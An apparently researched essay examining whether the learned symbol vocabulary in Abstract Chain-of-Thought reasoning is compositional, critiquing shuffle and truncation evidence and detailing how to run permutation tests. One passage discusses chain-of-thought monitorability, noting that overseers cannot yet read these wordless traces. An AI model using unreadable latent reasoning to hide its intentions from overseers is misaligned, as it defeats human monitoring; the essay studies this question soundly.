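# Testing whether learned reasoning tokens are compositional: shuffling their order and cutting them short

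## Reasoning tokens without words and the claim that they form a language

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector using the vectors at earlier positions in the text. These revised vectors are called hidden states. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

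The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a model can only work out so much before it has to produce its next token, and many problems need more than that. The usual remedy is to have the model write an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down their working on a hard math problem. Everything a model produces between the question and its answer is its trace. A trace in ordinary language is a verbal chain of thought.

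Developers want shorter traces because every token requires another run through the model, which takes time and money. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, point out that many current reasoning models produce thousands of tokens per query. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argue that much of this is waste, because the model spends nearly the same computation on each word even though most are there for fluency and only a few require difficult planning. Another argument against reasoning in words is that picking one word discards whatever else the hidden state contained. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares this to the definition lost when a photograph is digitized.

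### Vectors and symbols in place of words

Latent reasoning tokens are parts of a model's reasoning trace that are not readable words. Some are continuous vectors, which can take any value, and others are discrete symbols from a fixed list. The continuous kind became prominent first, mainly through two methods, Coconut and CODI.

Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues at Meta, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of having the model pick a word. Training begins with written reasoning, then replaces the written steps one at a time from the front, each with a fixed number of vectors, until none remain. The training signal comes only from the remaining text, so a vector has to help predict what follows but doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced. With GPT-2, a small model, and six vectors per problem, Coconut reached 34.1% on GSM8k, a set of grade-school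 word problems, compared with 42.9% for verbal reasoning and 16.5% for answering with no trace. On logic puzzles Coconut beat verbal reasoning, and Hao and colleagues concluded that its vectors held several candidate next steps at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later found that such models almost always give the same answers to those puzzles when the latent reasoning tokens are removed, which is a good reason not to assume that a model uses a trace just because it produces one.

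*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher is trained on the written-out solution followed by the answer, while the student produces six vectors before the answer. To do this, the student feeds hidden states back into the model much as Coconut does, but through a small extra network. Training pulls the student's hidden states toward the teacher's in every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". With GPT-2 on GSM8k, CODI nearly matched verbal reasoning, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%.

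Both methods have had trouble with larger models. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, scored 16.9% with Coconut and 7.3% with CODI on an expanded version of GSM8k, against 83.1% with verbal reasoning. It scored 27.4% when trained to answer directly, so the vectors appear to have lowered its accuracy. These baseline figures deserve some caution because Chang and colleagues took them from earlier papers and were promoting a rival method.

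The rival method uses discrete symbols, which can recur in other problems and which a researcher can count, move or delete. Chang and colleagues render written reasoning as an image, group the image features into a list of symbols, and train a decoder to turn the symbols back into text. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a separate network to compress each run of 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes, and then let models reason in a mixture of codes and words. Their reasoning traces were 17% shorter on average. In both methods, every symbol begins as a compressed piece of written reasoning, so a researcher can look to that text for the symbol's meaning.

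### How Abstract Chain-of-Thought works

The symbols in Abstract Chain-of-Thought have no such origin. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research published the method in *Thinking Without Words* in April 2026. They add 64 abstract tokens to a model's vocabulary, named after single letters and then pairs of letters, along with two markers that open and close a trace. Abstract tokens are discrete latent reasoning tokens from a reserved vocabulary that had no meaning before training. Their embeddings start as random numbers. A trace may contain at most 128 abstract tokens, and software inserts the closing marker if the model reaches that limit. After the closing marker, the model writes its response in ordinary text.

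A symbol with a random embedding is useless to the model at first. Ramji and colleagues tried going straight to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, but the resulting model was slightly worse than the one they started with. So they added a warm-up before RL, with three rounds of two phases each. The examples come from a public dataset, and each contains a question, a verbal chain of thought and a reference answer.

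In the first phase of a round, the training text consists of the question, the verbal chain of thought, an abstract trace, and the answer, in that order. An attention mask lets the abstract positions attend to the question and the verbal reasoning. The answer positions can attend to the question and the abstract trace, but not to the verbal reasoning, so information from that reasoning can reach the answer only through the abstract positions. Ramji and colleagues call this bottlenecked training. The model learns to predict both the abstract tokens and the answer.

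In the first round, the model does not yet know how to use the symbols, so the procedure fills the abstract positions at random. For each step of the verbal reasoning, it draws a random number of symbols, between one and half the step's length in tokens, and picks each symbol with equal probability from the 64. Ramji and colleagues also tried cycling through the symbols and making some much more common than others, but drawing them with equal probability worked best. From the second round on, the model chooses the symbols itself, given the question and the verbal reasoning.

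The second phase removes the verbal reasoning, because the finished model will have only the question to work from. The model generates an abstract trace from the question alone, the procedure attaches the reference answer, and the model trains on the combination. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from traces it generated itself. Constrained decoding prevents the model from drifting back into words, which it would probably do otherwise. At each step, software sets the probability of every token except the 64 symbols and the closing marker to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

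After three rounds comes reinforcement learning, again under constrained decoding. For each question the model produces a group of attempts, each with its own trace and response. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores the attempts from 0 to 10. If attempt *k* has score R_k, its advantage is

A_k = (R_k − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a penalty for straying too far from the warmed-up model. This runs for a million attempts.

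Reinforcement learning is the only stage that favors one sequence of symbols over another because it led to a better answer. In the warm-up, the model learns to predict whatever symbols it has been given or has generated, good or bad. If the order of the symbols comes to mean something, that most likely happens during reinforcement learning. Ramji and colleagues take much the same view, describing the warm-up as the stage for learning embeddings and reinforcement learning as the stage for learning sequences. But by default, reinforcement learning updates apply to the response as well as the trace, so a higher score afterward may come partly from the model getting better at writing responses.

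### What passes through the bottleneck

Ramji and colleagues support the mask with a piece of information theory. They write

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H_Z | X, Z).

I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. C is the verbal chain of thought, Y the answer, X the question, Z the sequence of abstract symbols, and H_Z the hidden states at the positions of those symbols. Given the question and the symbols, the answer can contain no more information about the verbal reasoning than those hidden states do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a general theorem that processing data cannot add information about its original source. The theorem applies here because the mask makes the hidden states the only route from the reasoning to the answer.

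Z stands to the right of the bar on both sides, so the inequality takes the symbols as already known. It limits the information that passes through in addition to the symbols, not how much information the symbols themselves can carry. Suppose that two different chains of thought for the same question got the same random string of symbols. The symbols alone could not distinguish the two cases. The hidden states would still differ, because the abstract positions had attended to different reasoning, and the answer positions could use that difference.

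In the first round, the content of the reasoning can get through only in the hidden states. The procedure picks the symbols at random, so which symbols appear is unrelated to the problem, although their number is loosely related because longer steps tend to get more. By a rough count, the hidden states are also a much larger channel. A full trace of 128 symbols, each chosen from 64, can specify at most 768 bits. A hidden state in a model of this size is a vector of several thousand numbers, and there is one at every layer for each of up to 128 positions. Ramji and colleagues describe the channel's capacity in terms of hidden states, which grow in number with the length of the trace.

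The inequality also stops applying once the warm-up examples with verbal reasoning are gone. When the finished model answers a question, there is no C, and the hidden states at the abstract positions depend only on the question and the symbols generated so far. A trace could then help in at least two ways. The model might store intermediate results in its choice and ordering of symbols. Or the symbols might act as filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem but give the model extra positions at which to compute. The training method allows either, or a mixture.

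### How well it performs

The main results are for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The token counts in the table are averages per problem and include both the trace and the response.

| How Qwen3-8B was prepared | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
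| Training on answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6% | 169 |
| Verbal reasoning | 89.8% | 1,522 |
| Verbal reasoning, then RL | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Abstract tokens, RL without warm-up | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and RL | 90.8% | 144 |

Abstract Chain-of-Thought comes within 1.8 points of the best verbal model with less than a tenth of the tokens. Ramji and colleagues claim up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. They define that ratio on the reasoning alone, but 11.6 is 1,671 divided by 144, and both of those totals include the response. The saving is real either way, though the ratio doesn't show how long the abstract traces are.

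The comparison with stepwise internalization is more relevant to what the symbols do. That method begins with written reasoning and removes it step by step during training until the model answers with no trace. It reached 88.6%, slightly above the abstract model's 88.0% after warm-up. The abstract model did better on two other benchmarks, by 0.6 points on AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions, and by 1.0 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. These differences are small and the models were trained differently, so the results are not conclusive, but they suggest that a good part of the benefit of written reasoning can be stored in the model's weights and used without a trace.

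The pause-token baseline suggests the opposite. It gives the model 128 copies of one meaningless token before it responds, and the model did worse than with no further training. Extra positions alone evidently did not help a model that had learned to use them only in this way. But the pause-token model did not go through the three-round warm-up or the reinforcement learning, so the 12-point gap between it and the full abstract method reflects several differences at once.

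After reinforcement learning, the abstract model overtook the verbal one on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 60.8 against 58.4, and on HotpotQA, with 58.8 against 58.1. With Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, the abstract model scored 94.6% on MATH-500 and the verbal one 95.0%. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, the abstract model scored 24.4% and the verbal one 25.6%. But the abstract model used 3,438 tokens per AIME problem on average, and at most 128 of these can belong to the trace. The remaining 3,300 or more were ordinary text written after the trace. The model still seems to do most of its written work in words on problems this difficult, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of what the abstract tokens contribute.

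### The claim about compositional behavior

Ramji and colleagues call what the model learns a "reasoning language". Part of their evidence is that the frequencies of its symbols roughly follow a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages. The stronger evidence is that order matters. When they shuffled the abstract tokens before the trained model responded, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. (The starting figure differs from the one in their main results by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500.) Cutting traces off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%, but they treat that result as a sign of how compact the traces are, not as evidence that the tokens form a language.

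They write that the drop under shuffling offers "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior over the new vocabulary". A code is compositional if the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. For example, anyone who knows the ten digits and the rule for place value can read 4,072 without having seen it before. The opposite is a holistic code, in which only whole strings have meanings, as with a password.

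"Compelling evidence" is strong language for one experiment, and Ramji and colleagues are more careful in the paper's closing discussion, where they speak of a "compositionality hypothesis". They leave it to future work to study how the model forms concepts out of abstract tokens, which they say would lend the hypothesis "mechanistic support". So they claim that the model behaves as if the code were compositional, but leave open whether anything inside the model works that way. Shuffling is supposed to establish the claim about behavior.

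Whether the tokens are compositional matters to people who want to monitor how a model reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that people can check reasoning in human language for an intent to misbehave. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo acknowledge in a follow-up post that they cannot yet do this for abstract traces in terms a human could follow. If the code is compositional, an overseer could hope to work out what the 64 symbols mean and how they combine, and then read new traces. If it is holistic, or if the symbols are filler, a dictionary of symbols would be useless and the overseer would have to look at the hidden states instead.

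## What order sensitivity does and does not say about compositional structure

Ramji and colleagues infer a property of the code from a drop in accuracy. Whether that inference is valid depends on what compositionality requires, and especially on whether it requires order.

### What makes a code compositional

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the definition in a formal version that comes from the logician Richard Montague:

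m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k)).

Here m assigns a meaning to each expression, F is a rule that builds a larger expression out of e₁ to e_k, and G is a matching rule that builds the larger expression's meaning. Philosophers call the ability to understand new combinations productivity, and the most common argument that natural languages are compositional is based on it.

The equation does not require F to depend on order. In English, "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats", while in "red triangle" the position of each word shows its role. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) treats these as two kinds of composition and measures them separately.

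The definition is also very easy to satisfy if one can choose the meanings afterward. The encyclopedia describes a 1994 proof by Zadrozny that one can make any assignment of meanings to strings compositional by replacing the meanings with more complicated ones that still contain the originals. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, found a similar problem in practice. They scored codes by how well a formula could rebuild each message from vectors standing for its parts. Random and holistic codes correctly scored badly with a simple formula, but they also scored well when a small neural network replaced it.

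Anyone who claims that a code is compositional has to say what its parts are, what they mean and how they combine. For abstract tokens, nobody has settled even what the parts are. The unit of meaning could be a single symbol or a run of several. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "a lot of" as an example of a phrase that could be treated as a single unit. Shuffling single symbols would break up such runs, and accuracy would fall because the parts were destroyed, even if their order didn't matter.

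Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled ordinary-text reasoning about AIME 2025 problems. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78.00% with the original traces, 77.67% when all the words in a trace were shuffled, and 1.33% when the tokens, which are often only fragments of words, were shuffled.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

A drop in accuracy after shuffling might be offered as evidence for any of these claims:

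- The model uses the trace when it answers.
- The identity of the symbols matters, so that other symbols in the same places would change the answers.
- The order of the symbols matters.
- The code is compositional.

Some latent traces fail even the weakest of these. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to use Coconut's vectors, then exchanged the vectors between unrelated multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% before the exchange and 61.0% after. Exchanging written reasoning instead lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The model was hardly using whatever structure the vectors had. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports a similar result for Monet, a model that reasons about images with latent vectors. Making all the vectors identical, across positions and across problems, barely changed the answers.

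If order matters, the model must be using the trace and telling at least some of the symbols apart, because shuffling could not affect a model that treated all symbols alike. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use order sensitivity as a training signal. They shuffle the lines of a written trace, measure how much less likely the original answer becomes, and reward the model for traces where the drop is large. A small model trained this way scored 46.8% on five unseen sets of puzzles, compared with 41.8% when the reward depended only on right answers and correct formatting. They interpret order sensitivity as a sign that the reasoning contributes to the answer, but don't claim that it reveals compositional structure.

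That restraint seems right to me as a matter of logic.

Order sensitivity alone can't establish whether a code is compositional, because order can matter in a code that has no compositional structure, and a code can be compositional without depending on order. A model can also produce a well-structured trace that has no effect on its answer.

### Three small codes

In a toy example, a sender transmits one of four equally likely meanings, 00, 01, 10 or 11, using two symbols. The receiver knows the code and guesses when a message fits more than one meaning.

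| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message for 00 | 00 | aa | ac |
| Message for 01 | 01 | bb | ad |
| Message for 10 | 10 | ab | bc |
| Message for 11 | 11 | ba | bd |
| Accuracy after swapping the two symbols | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the first symbol | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Code A is compositional and positional. Each symbol gives one digit, and its position shows whether that digit is the first or the second. Code B is holistic because the receiver has to look up each pair as a whole. Code C is compositional but order-free. The letter a or b gives the first digit and c or d gives the second, regardless of position.

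Swapping the symbols in A turns 01 and 10 into each other and leaves 00 and 11 unchanged, so the receiver gets half of the messages right. The same happens in B, where ab and ba turn into each other and aa and bb don't change. In C, "ca" still means 00 to a receiver that ignores order, so it gets every message right. (A neural network that has only ever seen a or b come first might still misread "ca" because the input is unfamiliar, which needs its own control.) The test gives the same result for a compositional code and a holistic one, and different results for two compositional codes.

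Truncation does not distinguish between the codes. Each code loses a symbol that carries one of its two bits, so accuracy falls to 50% however the symbols combine. Yu and colleagues note more generally that deleting steps removes information, while reordering them keeps the content of each step.

Code B is not perfectly holistic, because its first symbol reveals the second digit. No code this small can be perfectly holistic. Each symbol must divide the four meanings into two pairs, and there are only three ways to do so: by the first digit, by the second digit, or by whether the digits match. The two symbols need different divisions, so at least one of them must reveal a digit.

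Larger codes don't have this problem, and the result is the same. Korbak and colleagues list codes for 25 objects that combine five colors and five shapes. In their order-sensitive code, "da" is a blue circle and "ad" is a yellow square. If the letters are swapped, only the five messages with a double letter keep their meaning, or 20%. In their holistic code, which assigns each object a random pair of letters, three messages do, or 12%. The difference only reflects how many double letters each code contains. A third code uses separate letters for colors and shapes, so every message keeps its meaning if the receiver ignores order.

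Chaabouni and colleagues found the same thing in codes that neural networks had developed to communicate with each other. One network described an object in a three-symbol message, and a second network had to reconstruct the object from that message. Each object had two attributes, each with 100 possible values. In one code, two of the positions each stood mostly for a single attribute. In another, every position carried some information about both attributes, in a way the researchers could not decipher. Shuffling the symbols within each message reduced the second network's accuracy on the full object to about zero in both codes.

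A narrower intervention did distinguish the two codes. The researchers shuffled the symbols in one position across messages and left the other positions unchanged. When they shuffled the second position of the more compositional code, the receiver still got one attribute right 100% of the time, but the other only 3% of the time. In the entangled code, the same intervention reduced accuracy on both attributes, to 30% and 25%.

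### Some steps can come in any order

The effect of a shuffle also depends on the problem. Suppose a trace lists operations to apply to the number 4, which is given in the question. "+3, +5" gives 12 in either order, but "+3, ×2" gives 14 and "×2, +3" gives 11. All of these traces use the same code, with one symbol per operation, applied from left to right. That code would look insensitive to order if the benchmark contained only additions.

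Steps can also be independent of each other. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, draw a task as a graph, with an arrow from each step to any step that needs its result. Only one order follows the arrows if the graph is a single chain, but several do if it branches and merges. In (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), for example, either sum can be done first, as long as the multiplication comes last. A shuffle that swaps the two sums therefore produces another correct solution.

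Written mathematics is one of the clearest examples of a compositional code, yet models can often still use it after its lines are shuffled. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of traces for AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell only from 91.33% to 90.94%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose by a point. A likely reason is that a written line often states both its inputs and its result, so a reader can use it wherever it appears. The traces also tend to contain the final answer, which the model could copy, but copying does not fully explain the results. With the answer masked, GPT-OSS-120B scored 73.3%, and also shuffling the lines lowered its accuracy by only another two points.

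Shuffling lines reduced accuracy more on programming problems, where GPT-OSS-120B fell from 50.25% to 43.38% and OLMo from 55.91% to 46.31%. The paper's summary is therefore too strong in putting the loss below half a point in all three subjects tested. The mathematics results still show that a compositional trace can be shuffled with almost no loss of accuracy.

Holistic codes can lose accuracy when shuffled, and language sometimes doesn't, which weakens an analogy that Ramji and colleagues rely on. In their experiments, verbal traces lost accuracy under shuffling, which they say is expected given how much language the model has already learned. They take a similar loss in abstract traces as a sign of similar structure.

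A model whose score stays stable under shuffling may still represent order internally. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested 16 models by shuffling the rules in a problem without changing its correct answer. The hidden states of the more accurate models distinguished the orderings more clearly.

### Rival accounts of a latent trace

A latent trace might work in at least five ways. It might only provide extra computation, as filler tokens do. It might be a set of unordered cues, such as "geometry" and "uses a square root", that help wherever they appear. It might be a holistic code. It might be a fixed template, a familiar arrangement of symbols that the model has learned to rely on before it answers but that carries no information about the particular problem. Or it might be a compositional sequence, like the list of operations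 above.

Two further interventions help distinguish these accounts. A donor swap replaces a problem's trace, or the hidden states at the trace's positions, with those from another problem. A single-symbol substitution changes only one symbol in the trace. The table gives the predictions for each account in its pure form.

| Account | Shuffling | Truncation | Donor swap | Single-symbol substitution |
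|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation only | No change | Drop if the model needs the lost positions | No change if the traces are equally long | No change |
| Unordered cues | No change | Drop as cues disappear | Answers shift toward the donor's | A limited change, the same wherever the symbol stands |
| Holistic code | Drop | Drop | Answers shift toward the donor's | A jump to an unrelated meaning, or to none |
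| Fixed template | Drop | Drop if the model expects the missing part | No change | Drop if the new symbol breaks the pattern |
| Compositional sequence | Drop where order affects the result | Drop as steps disappear | Answers follow the donor's steps | A predictable change in one part of the result |

Truncation can lower accuracy under every account, so it is the least informative test. Shuffling divides the accounts into two groups, but the holistic code, the template and the compositional sequence are all in the same group. A donor swap distinguishes the template from the other two, because a trace from another problem fits the expected pattern just as well. Distinguishing a holistic code from a compositional one requires something like the substitution test, which checks whether a given symbol makes the same contribution in different traces.

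Accuracy alone may not show what a donor swap does. Suppose the donor problem starts from 10 and its trace is "+3, ×2", so its answer is 26. A model that applies this trace to a problem starting from 4 will answer 14. A tester who checked only for 26 would miss that the model had followed the donor's procedure.

Some latent traces clearly carry content. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports swapping hidden states between pairs of short problems that ended in the same input but had different intermediate results. Swapping at the marker that opens the trace changed the answer to the donor problem's in 90.1% of cases. Swapping at the first latent position did so in 80.1%, and at the fifth in 0.5%. The high rates at the early positions are hard to explain if those positions provide only extra computation or a template, but they don't show whether the model stores the intermediate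 result in a compositional form.

If a model's answers did not depend on its trace, no column would show a change. Real traces may also mix a few symbols that act as cues with many that are filler, so a small drop could come from a minority of the symbols or of the problems.

### What a shuffle can rule out

Shuffling is most useful for ruling out explanations of how a model uses its reasoning trace. If a model executes its trace as a program whose steps must come in order, some rearrangement of the steps must change its answers, so if accuracy survives every shuffle on problems where step order affects the result, the model is not using the trace that way. Researchers can apply this test without knowing what any of the symbols mean.

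If the reasoning tokens only provided extra computation, or only served as unordered cues, shuffling them would not change performance. Ramji and colleagues report a fall from 90.6% to 82.8%, so unless chance or unfamiliar input caused it, neither explanation is sufficient for their model. They also expected reinforcement learning to make the model more sensitive to order, and it did. But reinforcement learning rewards whole traces, so it could strengthen a memorized string or a template just as easily as a rule for combining symbols.

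The same two figures limit how much the order can matter. On 500 problems, they correspond to 453 correct answers with the original traces and 414 with shuffled ones. Only 47 problems were wrong with the original traces, so at least 367 of the 414 must have been right both times. The model therefore still solved at least 81% of the 453 problems when the symbols were shuffled.

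## Running the order-permutation test

In an order-permutation test, a researcher has a model generate a trace for each problem, shuffles the trace's parts, and gives the model the question again with the shuffled trace in place of the original. The researcher then compares the model's score with its score on unshuffled traces. Ramji and colleagues describe their version in one short paragraph, but every step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change the result by more than 50 points.

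### Generating and storing the traces

The model should produce each trace as it would in normal use, and the researcher should keep the full trace. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ceiling of a Task* that they saved only summary scores when they shuffled the reasoning of Qwen and DeepSeek models, so they can't count the sentences in those traces, for example.

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a different trace each time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected ten traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and He and colleagues collected four per problem.

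The unshuffled traces should go back into the model the same way as the shuffled ones. For three of the four models that He and colleagues tested, their software dropped a line break whenever it rebuilt the prompt around a stored trace. This happened with the unshuffled traces too, so the comparison was still fair. If they had used the scores from the original run as the baseline, the measured effect of shuffling would have included the effect of the missing line break.

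Ramji and colleagues don't say which kind of baseline they used. Their unshuffled scores for the abstract models are 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than in their main results, which suggests they reran those models. The verbal scores match the main results exactly, so they may come from the original runs.

### Choosing the unit to shuffle

Ordinary text can be shuffled by line, sentence, word or token. Yu and colleagues shuffle whole lines to keep meaningful units intact, though they don't claim each line is exactly one step. He and colleagues cut traces at line breaks and sentence ends. Shuffling large units tests only the order between them. Shuffling text tokens also breaks up words and numbers, so it destroys content along with order.

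Abstract traces have no spaces or line breaks, so Ramji and colleagues shuffled single symbols. This is the natural starting point because it requires no guess about which symbols belong together, but it also breaks up any runs of symbols that carry meaning as a group.

Shuffling at two scales would help with this. Suppose a trace has 120 symbols and the researcher cuts it into 30 blocks of four. Rearranging the blocks preserves at least 90 of the 119 pairs of neighboring symbols. Shuffling the symbols inside each block breaks up most of those pairs but keeps every symbol within three places of where it started. If accuracy falls much more when the symbols are shuffled inside blocks, the model probably depends on short runs of symbols. Ramji and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

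Chen and colleagues did something similar with text, shuffling either the lines of a trace or the words within each line. On CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems, shuffling the lines lowered OLMo-3.1-32B's score by about 10 points, while shuffling the words within lines lowered it by 52. Shuffling the words within lines did not lower DeepSeek-V3.1's score, so the scale at which order matters can differ between models on the same problems.

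### Drawing the permutations

A random permutation of a short trace may barely change it. Yu and colleagues guard against this with Kendall's τ, a measure of how similar two orderings are:

τ = (C − D) / (t(t − 1)/2).

Here t is the number of lines, C is the number of pairs of lines that are still in their original order, and D is the number of pairs that have switched. The original order has a τ of 1, the reversed order has −1, and random orders average 0. Yu and colleagues draw permutations until they find one with a τ of at most 0.3. If 200 draws produce none, they use the permutation with the lowest τ. They also discard permutations that leave the text unchanged, and skip traces with fewer than four lines.

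With four lines, 15 of the 24 possible orders pass this threshold. With 30 lines, about 99% of random orders do, so the rule matters mostly for short traces.

One permutation per trace is enough to estimate the average effect over a large set of problems, but not to tell which problems are sensitive to order. If a single shuffle turns a right answer into a wrong one, the problem may be sensitive to that particular arrangement or to nearly any change in order. Ten or twenty shuffles of the same trace would distinguish the two cases. Yu and colleagues use two, probably because they have to repeat the measurement throughout training. Ramji and colleagues give one score per condition and no spread across permutations. Abstract traces are at most 128 symbols long, so repeating the shuffle would take little compute, although extra shuffles can't make up for a small set of problems.

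### Repeated symbols weaken a shuffle

Swapping two copies of the same symbol changes nothing, so shuffling alters a trace less if the trace repeats a few symbols many times.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let f_s be the share of positions that symbol s fills. After a random shuffle, any given position holds s with probability f_s. The positions that held s to begin with make up a share f_s of the trace, and each of them holds s again with probability f_s. Adding this up over all the symbols gives

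expected share of positions left unchanged = Σ f_s².

If ten symbols are all different, the expected share is 10 × 0.1² = 10%. If one symbol appears six times and four others appear once each, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%. If one symbol appears eight times and two others appear once each, it is 66%.

This matters for Abstract Chain-of-Thought because its symbols are far from equally common. Ramji and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the model used one symbol, F, much more than any other. In a long trace, a shuffle would leave about 1.6% of positions unchanged if all 64 symbols were equally common. This would rise to about 7% if their frequencies followed a simple power law, with the second most common symbol half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on.

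The figure for real traces is probably higher, because frequencies pooled over many problems hide repetition within each trace. In the extreme case where half of the traces consist only of F and the other half only of G, the pooled frequencies would give an estimate that half of the positions stay the same after a shuffle, when all of them would.

The best remedy is to calculate Σ f_s² for every trace and report it next to the drop in accuracy. A researcher can also choose permutations that leave few positions unchanged, but repeated symbols limit how few. If one symbol fills six of ten positions, at least two of those six must hold it again after the shuffle, because only four other positions are available. Changing most positions also doesn't guarantee a thorough shuffle. Moving the first symbol to the end shifts every other symbol by one place while preserving all but one of the neighboring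 pairs.

Lines of text seldom repeat, so the same procedure disrupts a verbal trace more completely than an abstract one.

### Feeding the shuffled trace back

With discrete symbols, the simplest approach is to build a new input from the question, the opening marker, the shuffled symbols and the closing marker. The model then computes new hidden states at every position. Ramji and colleagues presumably did this, since they shuffled the actual symbols.

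A narrower test is to leave the symbols in place and move the hidden states that the model computed for the original trace. Suppose a trace means "+3, ×2" and the question gives the number 4. The hidden state at the second symbol may already contain the result, 14. If the researcher moves that state to the front, it still contains 14 and the model may still use it. If the researcher instead swaps the symbols and lets the model compute new states, the trace means "×2, +3" and the result is 11. Moving stored states therefore shows only whether their positions matter when the model reads them, whereas recomputing them shows whether order matters either while the model builds the states or while it reads them.

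A researcher who shuffles stored states also has to update the position information attached to them. A model reads earlier positions through attention, which adds up contributions from all of them, and Chen and colleagues point out that order has nearly no effect on attention apart from this position information. If the stored entries move but keep their old position information, the model's next computation will be the same as before, and the test will show no drop in performance whether or not the code depends on order.

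*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup for continuous vectors, in which the model computes each vector from the hidden state at the previous position and uses it as the input at the current one. If this loop keeps running during the test, the model will replace the shuffled vectors with new ones, so the researcher has to turn it off and supply the shuffled vectors as fixed inputs. Even then, each vector may contain the results of the steps before it, in which case shuffling the vectors is more like moving stored states than shuffling symbols.

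Some studies shuffle stored states without asking the model for an answer. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity for each sentence of its reasoning and fitted a statistical model to how that activity changed over time. The statistical model predicted the activity better than a simple linear baseline when the sentences were in their true order, but worse when they were shuffled. So the activity follows a regular sequence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the answers depend on that sequence.

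### Free and forced answers

After the trace, the model can either answer freely or be forced to complete a fixed phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". Chen and colleagues compared the two methods and found that they gave almost the same scores with the original traces. Without any trace, OLMo scored 28.3% on AIME 2025 when it answered freely and 0% when forced, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.3% and 0%.

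The difference comes from re-reasoning, where the model works the problem out again in its answer. Re-reasoning can hide the effect of a shuffle almost completely. When OLMo answered freely on CodeElo, it scored 55.2% with its trace and 49.0% without one. Deleting the whole trace lowered its score by only six points, so a shuffle would have had very little effect to detect. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used forced answers in all their shuffling experiments.

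He and colleagues also forced answers by closing the trace, supplying the beginning of a final answer, allowing at most 64 more tokens, and blocking the marker that would have let the model start reasoning again.

Ramji and colleagues let their models respond freely, and in their published examples the models do some of the mathematics in the response. One problem is to find an altitude of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15. After its abstract trace, the model names Heron's formula, gives the semi-perimeter as 21 and the area as 84, and divides to get 12.

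On AIME 2025, the abstract model wrote 3,438 tokens per problem, nearly all of them after the trace. Ramji and colleagues also trained a model on answers alone, with no trace, and it wrote 2,745 tokens per problem. They didn't report a shuffling test on AIME, and such a test would reveal little about the abstract tokens when the model can write its answer freely after the trace.

With free answering, the drop will usually understate how much the model depends on order. But forced answering is not always better. The abstract model learned in training to follow its trace with a full response, and it may do the last few steps there, so forcing an immediate answer could lower its score even with the original trace. Forced answering also makes no sense for AlpacaEval, which scores the response itself.

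For mathematics, the sensible approach is to run both versions, compare each with its own unshuffled baseline, and record response length. If responses get longer after a shuffle, the model is probably redoing the work.

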